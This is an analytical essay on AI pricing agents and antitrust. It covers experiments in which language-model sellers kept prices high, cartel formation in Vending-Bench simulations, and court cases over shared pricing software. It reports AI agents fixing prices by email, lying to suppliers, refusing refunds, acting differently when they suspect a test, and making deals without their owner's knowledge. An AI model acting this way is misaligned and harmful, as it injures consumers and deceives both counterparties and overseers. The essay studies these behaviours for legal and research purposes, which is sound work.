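Fish and colleagues reused the two-seller market from the 2020 Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In each period, each seller's model received a prompt containing the seller's instructions, its unit cost, the prices of the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. The model explained its reasoning, wrote down plans and insights for its next turn, and set a price. It needed these notes because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. The model had no information about how demand worked or whether its rival was a program, and the sellers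 could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In both, they made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies. In the "profit wording", they added that the model should not undermine profitability. In the "undercutting wording", they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

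The researchers ran each version 21 times. With the undercutting wording, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit wording, the sellers earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than the monopoly price. The remark about undercutting gave the model no new information, since agents with the profit wording consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

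A merchant could write either version in good faith. When the two sellers had different versions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less than its rival and earned more.

Fish and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This was a weak test, because the sentence is true at any discount factor below 1, including the 0.95 at which the Q-learning sellers colluded. With the sentence added, a set of the models' notes was 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the sentence drew attention to the future.

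In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then two months old, using the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, and the profit gain was about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level but captured less of the available profit than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

### Notes about price wars

The models' plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. About 60% of those came from sellers with the profit wording, which also charged more.

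To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model set its price again. They did this 3,024 times. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, a little under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted sentences in favour of undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

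Both treatments also erased everything else in the seller's notes, which might have changed the price by itself. But erasing the notes can't explain why prices went up in one treatment and down in the other, so the words themselves must have affected the price.

The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 for sellers with the undercutting wording and by 0.020 for sellers with the profit wording. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit wording had already inclined the model to avoid price wars, even when its notes didn't mention them. If so, the notes record only part of what influenced the price.

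Whether the sellers punished each other is less clear. Fish and colleagues estimated how closely each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. With the profit wording, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the seller in the next period, and the effect then roughly halved each period. With the undercutting wording, the seller's response was only about 0.002. The researchers describe these responses as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

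A response that small would do little to deter price cuts. In the 2020 experiment, cutting the price from 1.78 to 1.62 gained a seller 0.032 at first. If its rival had responded only as strongly as the estimate for GPT-4 with the profit wording, the cut would have cost the seller less than 0.02 afterwards, so undercutting would have been profitable. The estimate averages over ordinary price changes, and a model might respond more sharply to a sudden large cut. Still, the evidence of a threat that deters undercutting is weaker than for the Q-learning sellers. Fish and colleagues don't require such a threat in their definition of "algorithmic collusion", which covers any high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design.

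### Four companies' models in one market

Competing firms may well buy their pricing tools from different suppliers. In October 2026, Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek at their lowest reasoning settings. The instructions were a shortened form of the profit wording. In some markets all four sellers used the same model, in others two sellers used one model and two used another, and in one each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

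With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows the results when all four used the same model. The last two columns give the share of turns in which the model's notes mentioned each subject, across all the markets it took part in.

| Model | Profit gain | Average price | Notes mention collusion | Notes mention a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.79 | 1.91 | 21% | 4% |
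| Gemini (Google) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 23% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 34% | 53% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0.1% | 4% |

In 14 of the 20 runs with GPT, prices drifted to around 3, where most customers buy nothing. The sellers earned little despite charging a lot, so GPT's negative figure doesn't mean that they competed.

Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.92 in a market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers, higher than in the markets with only Gemini or only Claude, and 0.02 in the market with all four models.

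Lee explains these differences by each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price. This explanation fits the pattern, but the individual comparisons are statistically weak. Of the seven mixed markets, only the one with all four models differed clearly from its single-model counterparts after a correction for multiple tests, and only on one of Lee's two tests.

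The sellers that kept prices high gained less than some of their rivals. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee points out that a liability rule aimed at the firm that led prices up would catch the one that gained least from the collusion, while a rule aimed at the firm that gained most would catch a follower that never raised its price.

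The Gemini sellers lost out partly because they seldom retaliated. After period 30, they lowered their price only 22% of the time in the period after a rival undercut them, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Yet a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Lee counted undercuts as small as 0.01, so a deep cut might have provoked a stronger response. If it would not have, these sellers were stuck at high prices rather than colluding in the economists' sense.

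### Agents that can write to each other

Agents that can send messages don't have to coordinate through prices alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game between three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

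When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the matching alone doesn't establish it, because competition also pushes sellers with the same costs and similar products towards the same price. To tell collusion from competition, we need to know how far the price was above cost and what happened to a seller that went below it. The messages in the first version are much better evidence, because the agents wrote that they were setting a price floor.

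Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has found similar agreements in a longer simulation. Its *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on the final bank balance. In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a round from July 2026 in which the models could email each other under human names. Each paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then charged $2.14. This cut its margin from 65 cents to 64, and the water sales of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the scheme. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management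 and asked for a penalty.

The agents agreed in words on a minimum price but had no way to enforce it, so the agreement failed immediately, at the first incentive to undercut it. Economists would therefore hesitate to call this collusion, but US law would forbid the same agreement between human managers, even if one of them broke it the same day. Whether software can make such an agreement on its owner's behalf is a separate question.

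Anthropic's models also differ from version to version in how readily they form cartels. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models had. Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds.

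A firm that moves from one version of a language model to the next could therefore start or stop colluding without changing its instructions. An investigator would need to know which version was setting prices on which dates, and what tests the firm had seen before it switched.

These simulations also put agents under more pressure than most workplaces would. Andon Labs has told models to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model), describes Arena instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Prompts like these make cartels more likely, and a firm that used one would find it harder to claim that its agent's conduct was a surprise. The simulated cartels are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if a shop simply asked it for good prices.

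Some models also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled a paper explaining the simulation's demand model, and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. If a model believes it is being tested, its choice to collude or refuse is not a reliable guide to how it would behave in a real market.

### Learning about cartels from text

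A Q-learning seller starts with a table of numbers and can learn about price wars only by taking part in them. A language model's training text very probably includes economics papers, business advice and reports of antitrust cases. When the model starts setting prices, it can already describe a price war, explain why sellers avoid one and suggest a minimum price.

Language models coordinate much faster than Q-learning sellers. In Lee's experiment, markets with four Claude sellers settled within 10 to 15 periods, and Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. The objection that Q-learning sellers learn too slowly to be practical therefore does not apply to language models.

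Language models also depend less on a familiar partner. Q-learning sellers mostly failed to collude with partners they had not trained with, but Gemini and Claude, which come from different companies, reached 0.92 together. They had not trained together as sellers, but both had learned from text what a stable high price looks like.

This knowledge can keep prices high even if nobody has made a threat. A language model may avoid cutting its price because its training text describes price wars as ruinous, even if its rival would not respond. Lee's late-period figures fit this possibility, since the Gemini and Claude sellers rarely responded to an undercut but mostly kept their own prices unchanged.

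Fish and colleagues say it is not yet known which part of GPT-4's training made it avoid price wars, because researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents. They suggest that later models could learn to price this way from antitrust cases and research papers, including their own. If so, a case against one colluding agent might make others more likely to collude.

Using a language model also divides the training history between companies. The owner of a Q-learning seller can record all of its training, from the first Q-table to the last price. A shop that uses a language model has its prompts, its logs and perhaps some test results. The model's developer has the training data, which it probably didn't choose with pricing in mind.

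### Can written reasons prove intent?

In the text-messaging case, the customers' best evidence was an executive's email. A language-model agent can produce a written explanation for every price it sets. These explanations could help investigators, but they may not describe what produced the prices.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. When models were given example questions whose correct option was always A, they became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models that reason at length before answering. When these models used a hint placed in the question, their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Lee cites the 2023 work as a reason to treat the pricing agents' notes as description rather than as evidence of what drove their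 prices.

Lee's own results support that caution. DeepSeek wrote about collusion more than any other model, yet half of its single-model markets ended near the competitive price, and even in those markets its agents described the outcome as tacit collusion. GPT hardly ever mentioned collusion or cooperation, but charged the highest average price of the four. Searching the logs for mentions of collusion would therefore have cast suspicion on some competitive sellers and missed the most expensive ones.

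The explanations can also be wrong about the market. In four of the single-model Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. By Lee's demand formula, each was earning about 0.034 a period, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. The notes show that the agents favoured cooperation, but the high price was not based on a sound calculation of profit.

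Written reasons still have some value as evidence. Fish and colleagues replaced the sellers' notes and showed that changing the words changes the price, which is better evidence than the notes alone. An investigator with the saved prompts and the same version of the model could run the same test on a real seller. If removing a plan to avoid a price war did not change the next price, the plan would be a poor explanation for it. The effect in the experiment was modest, though, and a real seller's notes might also explain only a small part of its high price.

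Researchers can sometimes check an agent's reasoning against what it did next. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 reasoned that it was paying a supplier about 1.2 times a benchmark price, and that it would ask a new supplier for about 0.95 times the benchmark, which is 79% of what it was really paying. It then emailed the new supplier a list of prices it said its previous distributor had charged, and every one was between 78% and 80% of the real price. A match that close is hard to explain unless the reasoning shaped the email.

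An investigator could check for a cartel in a similar way, by comparing an agent's notes, emails and prices. If the agent proposes a price floor of $2.15 in its notes, offers rivals the same floor by email and then moves its price to $2.15, the three records support one another. A note with only the words "avoid a price war" is much weaker evidence, and would not prove an agreement even if a human manager had written it.

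An agent's answer about whether it would collude would be poor evidence of how it would set prices. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. A merchant could be reassured by this and still end up with the high prices seen in their experiment, though the answer might help to show that the merchant meant no harm.

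An investigator may learn more from the logs about the people who deployed the agent than about the agent. Suppose an agent emails three competitors on Monday to propose a minimum price, and a manager reads the exchange on Tuesday and leaves the agent running. The manager now knows about the proposal, whatever produced the agent's words. If nobody at the firm opened the logs, they show only what the firm could have known, and the investigator would have to ask why nobody looked.

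## Casino hotels that shared a pricing program

In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices. Prosecutors said he and other sellers had agreed on prices and then written code that made their pricing software follow the agreement. *United States v. Topkins* was legally simple because the sellers had agreed before they wrote any code.

In other cases, plaintiffs start from the pricing software and have to persuade a court that there was an agreement behind it. Two US appeals courts have ruled on such claims, both involving Cendyn's hotel-pricing software. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Las Vegas hotel guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit by Atlantic City guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026).

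Neither court decided whether the hotels had fixed prices. In both cases the hotels asked the trial judge to dismiss the lawsuit before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and data. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether those allegations make an illegal agreement plausible.

### How a court infers an agreement

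Outsiders seldom have direct proof of a conspiracy, so courts let them argue from circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs usually begin with parallel conduct, meaning that competitors behaved alike. Since that isn't enough alone, they also need plus factors, and the Third Circuit lists three main kinds:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors assuring one another that they will act together

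When competitors coordinate through a common partner, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. A price-fixing agreement among competitors is illegal in itself, so plaintiffs who prove a rim don't also have to prove that it harmed competition. Without a rim, they can show only separate contracts between the hub and each competitor.

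### What the Atlantic City guests allege

The guests allege that each casino-hotel connected Cendyn's Rainmaker software to its booking records and continuously sent it private data on room rates and occupancy. The program allegedly combined this with the same kind of data from competing hotels and recommended room rates several times a day, which loaded automatically into each hotel's system.

Everyone agrees the hotels could change the recommended rates. The guests say Cendyn made this difficult by reserving overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scoring each hotel on how often it used them. Only certain employees had permission to override a rate.

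The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. The Las Vegas guests used the same figure, which they took from Cendyn's website and marketing materials, and the Ninth Circuit noted that the record didn't contain the hotels' actual rate. Even if the figure is accurate, a hotel may innocently accept most recommendations because they are good or because checking them takes time. A log of rejected prices would be more useful because it would show whether hotels mostly overrode the program to charge less and how Cendyn responded.

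The guests' price figures come from New Jersey's gambling regulators. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, so their room revenue was about 19% higher.

Some of the 2022 increase must come from general inflation. The earlier figures may partly reflect the opening of the Hard Rock casino-hotel in 2018. If the totals include it, the new hotel would have added to combined revenue and could have left more rooms empty elsewhere. But extra rooms should push rates down, and by 2019 average rates at the other hotels had risen by about $15 to $60. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, showed no clear trend in its rates, and its occupancy mostly rose.

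The hotels objected that their conduct wasn't parallel, because they had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018. The Third Circuit answered that the relevant conduct was their continued use of it once all of them had it. The judges reasoned that collusion could have begun later, as more competitors supplied data and the software improved. This reasoning is plausible, and the German petrol stations offer some support, since margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software. It also makes the theory harder to test, because the alleged conspiracy no longer has to have started when any particular hotel adopted the software.

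### Empty rooms at higher prices

To show motive, the guests point out that the hotels had been short of money for years after the 2008 recession, that there were few of them, and that new competitors could not easily enter the market. These facts would give the hotels a reason to want higher rates whether or not they had agreed on anything.

Their argument about self-interest is more specific to casinos. A hotel guest may also gamble, so an empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel. In an invented example, a casino-hotel rents 800 of its 1,000 rooms at $150 a night, and each guest brings in another $80 from the casino and costs $30 to serve. If it cuts its rate to $130 and its rivals don't respond, it attracts 100 more guests.

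| | Gain from extra guests | Loss on existing guests | Net effect per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep their rates; guests gamble | $18,000 | $16,000 | +$2,000 |
| Rivals keep their rates; guests don't gamble | $10,000 | $16,000 | −$6,000 |
| Rivals match the cut, so only 30 extra guests come; guests gamble | $5,400 | $16,000 | −$10,600 |

In the first two rows, a price cut that would lose money for an ordinary hotel is profitable for a casino hotel because of its gambling income. This is why the judges thought casinos were special. They concluded that the hotels' failure to cut rates supported an inference of collusion, adding that "we can think of no other explanation."

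The third row gives a lawful explanation, tacit collusion. A hotel that expects its rivals to match a price cut will keep its rate high without any agreement. The judges acknowledged earlier in their opinion that in a market with few sellers, motive and apparent action against self-interest may reflect only this kind of anticipation. Gambling income makes a price cut more attractive, but it doesn't stop rivals from responding.

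The guests have a better argument based on how pricing changed over time. They say the hotels had set rates independently for years and kept them low to bring in gamblers. If there were already few hotels and rivals could already see one another's rates, anticipation alone doesn't explain why this strategy ended around 2018. The hotels might have had other reasons to change it. Regulators' reports cited by the judges show casino revenue falling from about 72% of the industry's total in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. That shift could have caused the new pricing or partly resulted from it.

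The guests cite industry events, the exchange of data through the software, and statements by Cendyn as signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a trade publication in May 2020, a former Cendyn vice-president encouraged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition. The remark appeared almost two years after the alleged conspiracy began, so it is weak evidence of how the conspiracy started. The guests also allege that Cendyn led discussions in which hotel executives talked about avoiding price wars. Notes from those discussions could be much stronger evidence, depending on what the hotels told one another.

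### Finding the rim

The trial judge had dismissed the case because she did not think the guests had shown an agreement among the hotels. In her view, they had not explained how the software passed confidential information from one hotel to another, or even shown that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

The Third Circuit disagreed. The guests had alleged that each hotel knew that its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data and that its competitors knew this too. Each allegedly followed the recommendations believing that the others would not undercut it. If that is true, the hotels had a common plan even if they never spoke to one another. The hotels' ability to override the software didn't matter much, because a price-fixing agreement is illegal even if the parties sometimes break it.

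The judges also said that the guests didn't need to explain how the program worked. It belongs to Cendyn, and the guests can't examine it before discovery. The judges made no finding about how it worked and said the guests would face a higher burden at the next stage.

This is a reasonable way to treat plaintiffs who lack access to the code. But the judges also relied on the generalisation that pricing algorithms tend to find patterns in data collected from many firms. Many don't, including the programs that Baek and colleagues studied, which each used only its own firm's prices and sales. Cendyn's records should show what its program did with the data.

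The hotels' supporters warned that the guests' theory would make it illegal for petrol stations to use the same pricing formula in Excel. The judges replied that those stations would be using their spreadsheets separately, whereas Rainmaker allegedly collected private data from competitors and used it to coordinate their prices. The judges used a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Under her test, if it is illegal for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for an algorithm to do so.

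### A different claim in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas guests had also accused the hotels of agreeing among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed that claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal. They argued instead that each hotel's licence with Cendyn was an agreement, and that the licences together had raised prices.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that a licence is an agreement but held that these licences didn't restrain competition between hotels. The licences required the hotels to pay for the software but left them free to reject its recommended prices and to use other products. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but each still wants to win customers from the others.

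The comparison works for general information about customers, but less well for a program that recommends prices to competing hotels based on one another's private data. The guests hadn't alleged that the program did this, and the judges noted in a footnote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

They also refused to consider the licences as a group, because the guests hadn't shown that each one had its own effect on competition. That approach could miss a real effect if pricing software raises margins only once competitors have it too, as it did at the German petrol stations. A court that looked only at the first contract would then find nothing wrong with it, and the second contract would have an effect only because the first was already in place.

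The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes its request that a larger group of judges rehear the case. The court refused on 11 December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 20 April 2026. Declining review doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with the ruling, and there was no second appeals decision to compare the ruling with until three months later.

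### Do the rulings conflict?

Lawyers disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describe a split between the courts in nearly identical cases. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict that could reach the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions can largely be reconciled because the guests made different claims and alleged different facts.

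| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim on appeal** | Separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices | Hotels agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's prices |
| **Did Cendyn use one hotel's private data to price another's rooms?** | Guests did not allege it | Guests alleged it |
| **Overrides** | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn discouraged and scored overrides |
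| **Result** | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Arnold & Porter are right about what the courts decided. The Ninth Circuit never considered whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another. It also said that hotels that agreed to follow Cendyn's recommendations would break the law even if the recommendations weren't binding. The clearer disagreement is between the Third Circuit and the Nevada trial judge who dismissed the original hub-and-spoke claim. The New Jersey trial judge had found the Nevada judge's reasoning persuasive.

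The appeals judges differed in how suspicious they were. Both groups of guests complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and started charging more for fewer guests. In the Las Vegas case, the judges saw nothing wrong with this as long as each hotel had decided independently to maximise its profit. In the Atlantic City case, similar behaviour helped persuade the judges that the hotels might not have decided independently.

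A future case could produce a direct conflict. If guests in Nevada alleged that hotels knowingly fed private data into a shared program, but had no evidence that the hotels had discussed it, the Atlantic City ruling would help them. The Las Vegas ruling leaves the question open, although it holds that a hotel may choose software knowing that its competitors already use it.

The lawsuits concern the same products, but only the Atlantic City guests allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to set another's prices. The software may have worked differently in the two cities, or one group may have alleged more than the other. The contracts, the code and the records of the program's inputs would help show which explanation is right.

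### RealPage and the data a program learns from

A larger dispute over rents better shows what to look for in such records. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. The department also alleged that landlords shared sensitive information at meetings hosted by RealPage.

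The two sides settled in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between using a competitor's data to train a program, for example to estimate how likely tenants are to renew after a rent increase, and using it at runtime, when the program recommends a rent for a particular flat. A competitor's current rents and vacancies are especially sensitive at runtime, because the program can use them to adjust a building's rent to what that competitor is doing now.

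With narrow exceptions, the settlement bans RealPage from using competitors' private data at runtime. RealPage may train on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It must also retrain its existing models to meet these limits, since a model can keep using what it learned from data even after the data is deleted.

RealPage's software could limit how far a recommended rent moved in a day, and the settlement also requires that limit to be the same for increases and decreases. A program that could raise a $2,000 rent by $100 in a day but lower it by only $20 would slow price cuts without any instruction to collude. An investigator who found such a limit would next need to find out who chose it and why. Cendyn allegedly discouraged hotels from rejecting its recommendations, and the settlement bars RealPage from doing the same to landlords.

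The settlement also restricts some uses of a shared program that involve no private data. RealPage sometimes created an artificial supply or demand curve without using any landlord's records. It may no longer use the same curve for competing landlords in the same local area. Landlords whose programs make the same assumptions about tenants might otherwise end up charging similar rents.

A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage settled without a trial and admitted nothing. It argues that the settlement also resolves antitrust claims brought by a group of states, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

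Renters brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The court has not decided who is right, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements are therefore not evidence that RealPage's software caused landlords to collude, although the terms show which features worried the government.

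### Separate programs

None of these cases involves two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. Harrington's two booksellers have no common supplier to act as a hub, share no private data, and don't know about each other's software. Nothing suggests an agreement between them, which would be the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

A customer who sued the booksellers could show parallel conduct, since both installed pricing software and raised their prices, and a motive, since both wanted higher profits. But evidence from the programs could weaken the customer's case. If a forced-deviation test showed that a bookseller would have lost money by cutting her price, because the rival's program would have punished the cut, then her high price was in her own interest even without an agreement. The better the programs had learned to collude in the economists' sense, the stronger this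 defence would be.

If the test showed that a price cut would have been profitable, the high price would look more like action against self-interest, even though the program might never have learned that undercutting would earn more. So evidence that helps an economist tell collusion from a failure to learn could mislead a court looking for an agreement.

Two firms might also buy the same program but keep their data apart, or ask the same language model for prices. The Third Circuit distinguished Rainmaker from software that firms use independently, so its reasoning would probably protect these firms unless there was other evidence of an agreement. Some state statutes now deal with common pricing algorithms directly. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade if it independently gives an outside company binding control over its prices. Neither court had to consider a firm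 whose own agent sets prices without asking anyone, or whether the firm would be responsible if that agent made an agreement.

If one of the booksellers later finds out that her competitor also uses a learning program, and she keeps her own because it is profitable, that knowledge alone would not be an agreement under either ruling.

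## When a firm's own agent colludes unasked

Hotels that share pricing software have at least chosen a common supplier, but a firm's own agent may make a deal with a competitor without being asked. Asil and Wollmann, in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* (2023), imagine that the manager of firm A hands pricing to a large language model that has internet access and can send emails. The model writes to the manager of firm B, "if you raise your prices by 20%, I'll raise mine". B's manager agrees and prices go up, possibly without A's manager knowing about the deal.

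Two human managers who exchanged those emails could both go to prison. Robert Crandall, a former president of American Airlines, allegedly phoned the chairman of Braniff, a rival airline, with much the same offer, and the chairman turned it down.

Asil and Wollmann argue that the model's deal is a crime too, and that both firms and B's manager could be guilty of it. Their evidence came from conversations with ChatGPT in July 2023. When they asked for one profit-maximising strategy in a two-firm market, it chose a "Collusive Pricing Strategy". When they posed as a competitor and proposed that both firms raise prices by 20%, it accepted. In other sessions it said it had no authority to decide, or suggested negotiating without breaking antitrust law. In simulations, newer models have since emailed rivals to propose minimum prices, so the scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2023.

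### Did anyone agree?

A section 1 case requires at least two separate parties, an agreement between them and an unreasonable restraint of trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as unreasonable without further inquiry, so Asil and Wollmann concentrate on the agreement.

Asil and Wollmann rely on *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court upheld the tobacco companies' convictions. The Court looked for "a unity of purpose" and said it could appear in an exchange of words. Asil and Wollmann add that assent depends on outward behaviour, so someone who says yes while secretly planning to cheat has still agreed. By that standard, an offer to raise prices by 20% and a reply accepting it are enough to form an agreement.

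They also argue that the firms share a purpose because both want the price that maximises their joint profit. This is less convincing, since firms with different costs would usually prefer different prices. But the emails themselves state a common purpose of raising prices together.

Asil and Wollmann have several replies to the objection that a program has no mind, so there can be no meeting of minds. Courts care more about the substance of price-fixing than its form. If deals made by software didn't count, firms could fix prices safely by having their software make the deals. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that we judge whether other people think by how they respond, and could judge machines the same way. Contract law also already recognises deals made by software.

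Contract law gives a better reason to find an agreement than the appeals to substance and policy, which explain why a court might want to find one but don't show that one exists. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, a program and a person can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what the program did. The drafters found the necessary intention in "the programming and use of the machine" and described the program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, firm A sent the email, just as it would have sent a letter, and the agreement is between firm A and firm B, whether or not the model has a mind.

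That reasoning could be enough for a civil case. A criminal case is harder, because legislatures wrote the rule for contracts and Congress has written no equivalent for conspiracies. Federal courts have held that a person who plots only with a government informer has not conspired with anyone, because the informer only pretended to agree. B's manager can argue that a program's outward assent isn't enough either.

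### Looking for the guilty knowledge

To convict a firm or a person of price-fixing, prosecutors must also prove intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that an action taken with "knowledge of its probable consequences" can meet this requirement if it has anticompetitive effects. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone wanted those effects, but recklessness or negligence is not enough.

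Asil and Wollmann look for this knowledge in the model itself. They cite ChatGPT's statements to them that collusion raises prices, harms consumers and is illegal in most places, and conclude that it knew what it was doing when it agreed to collude.

An agent's answer to a general question is weak evidence of what produced a particular email. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't lead a merchant to collude, but that answer was no guide to the prices it set. Better evidence would be notes the agent wrote at the time, predicting that firm B's agreement would allow firm A to charge more.

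Even so, a court would have to accept that a program can know something in the legal sense. Asil and Wollmann compare the model to a psychopath, who understands that the law forbids an act but doesn't feel that it is wrong. American courts generally don't let psychopaths plead insanity. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that criminal intent requires a conscience, but it doesn't show that a language model can know anything, since nobody doubts that a psychopath can.

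Their other argument is that courts have convicted firms without finding a single guilty employee. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer cashed several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together large enough that the bank had to report the transaction. The clerk who handled the cheques didn't know the reporting rule, and the employee who knew the rule didn't know about the cheques. The court added their knowledge together and held that the bank had knowingly broken the law, an approach called the doctrine of collective corporate knowledge. Other appeals courts have been less willing to accept the doctrine, and it works only for knowledge, because employees' innocent purposes can't be combined into a guilty one.

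The doctrine combines what different people know, so it can't show that firm A knew about the emails if no human there did. It would be more useful if several employees each knew some of the facts. Suppose an engineer at firm A had seen the model propose price-fixing during testing, an IT administrator had noticed that it emailed firm B every Monday, and a sales manager had noticed that B's prices always rose on Tuesday. None of them would know that there was a cartel, but a court that combined their knowledge might find that the firm did.

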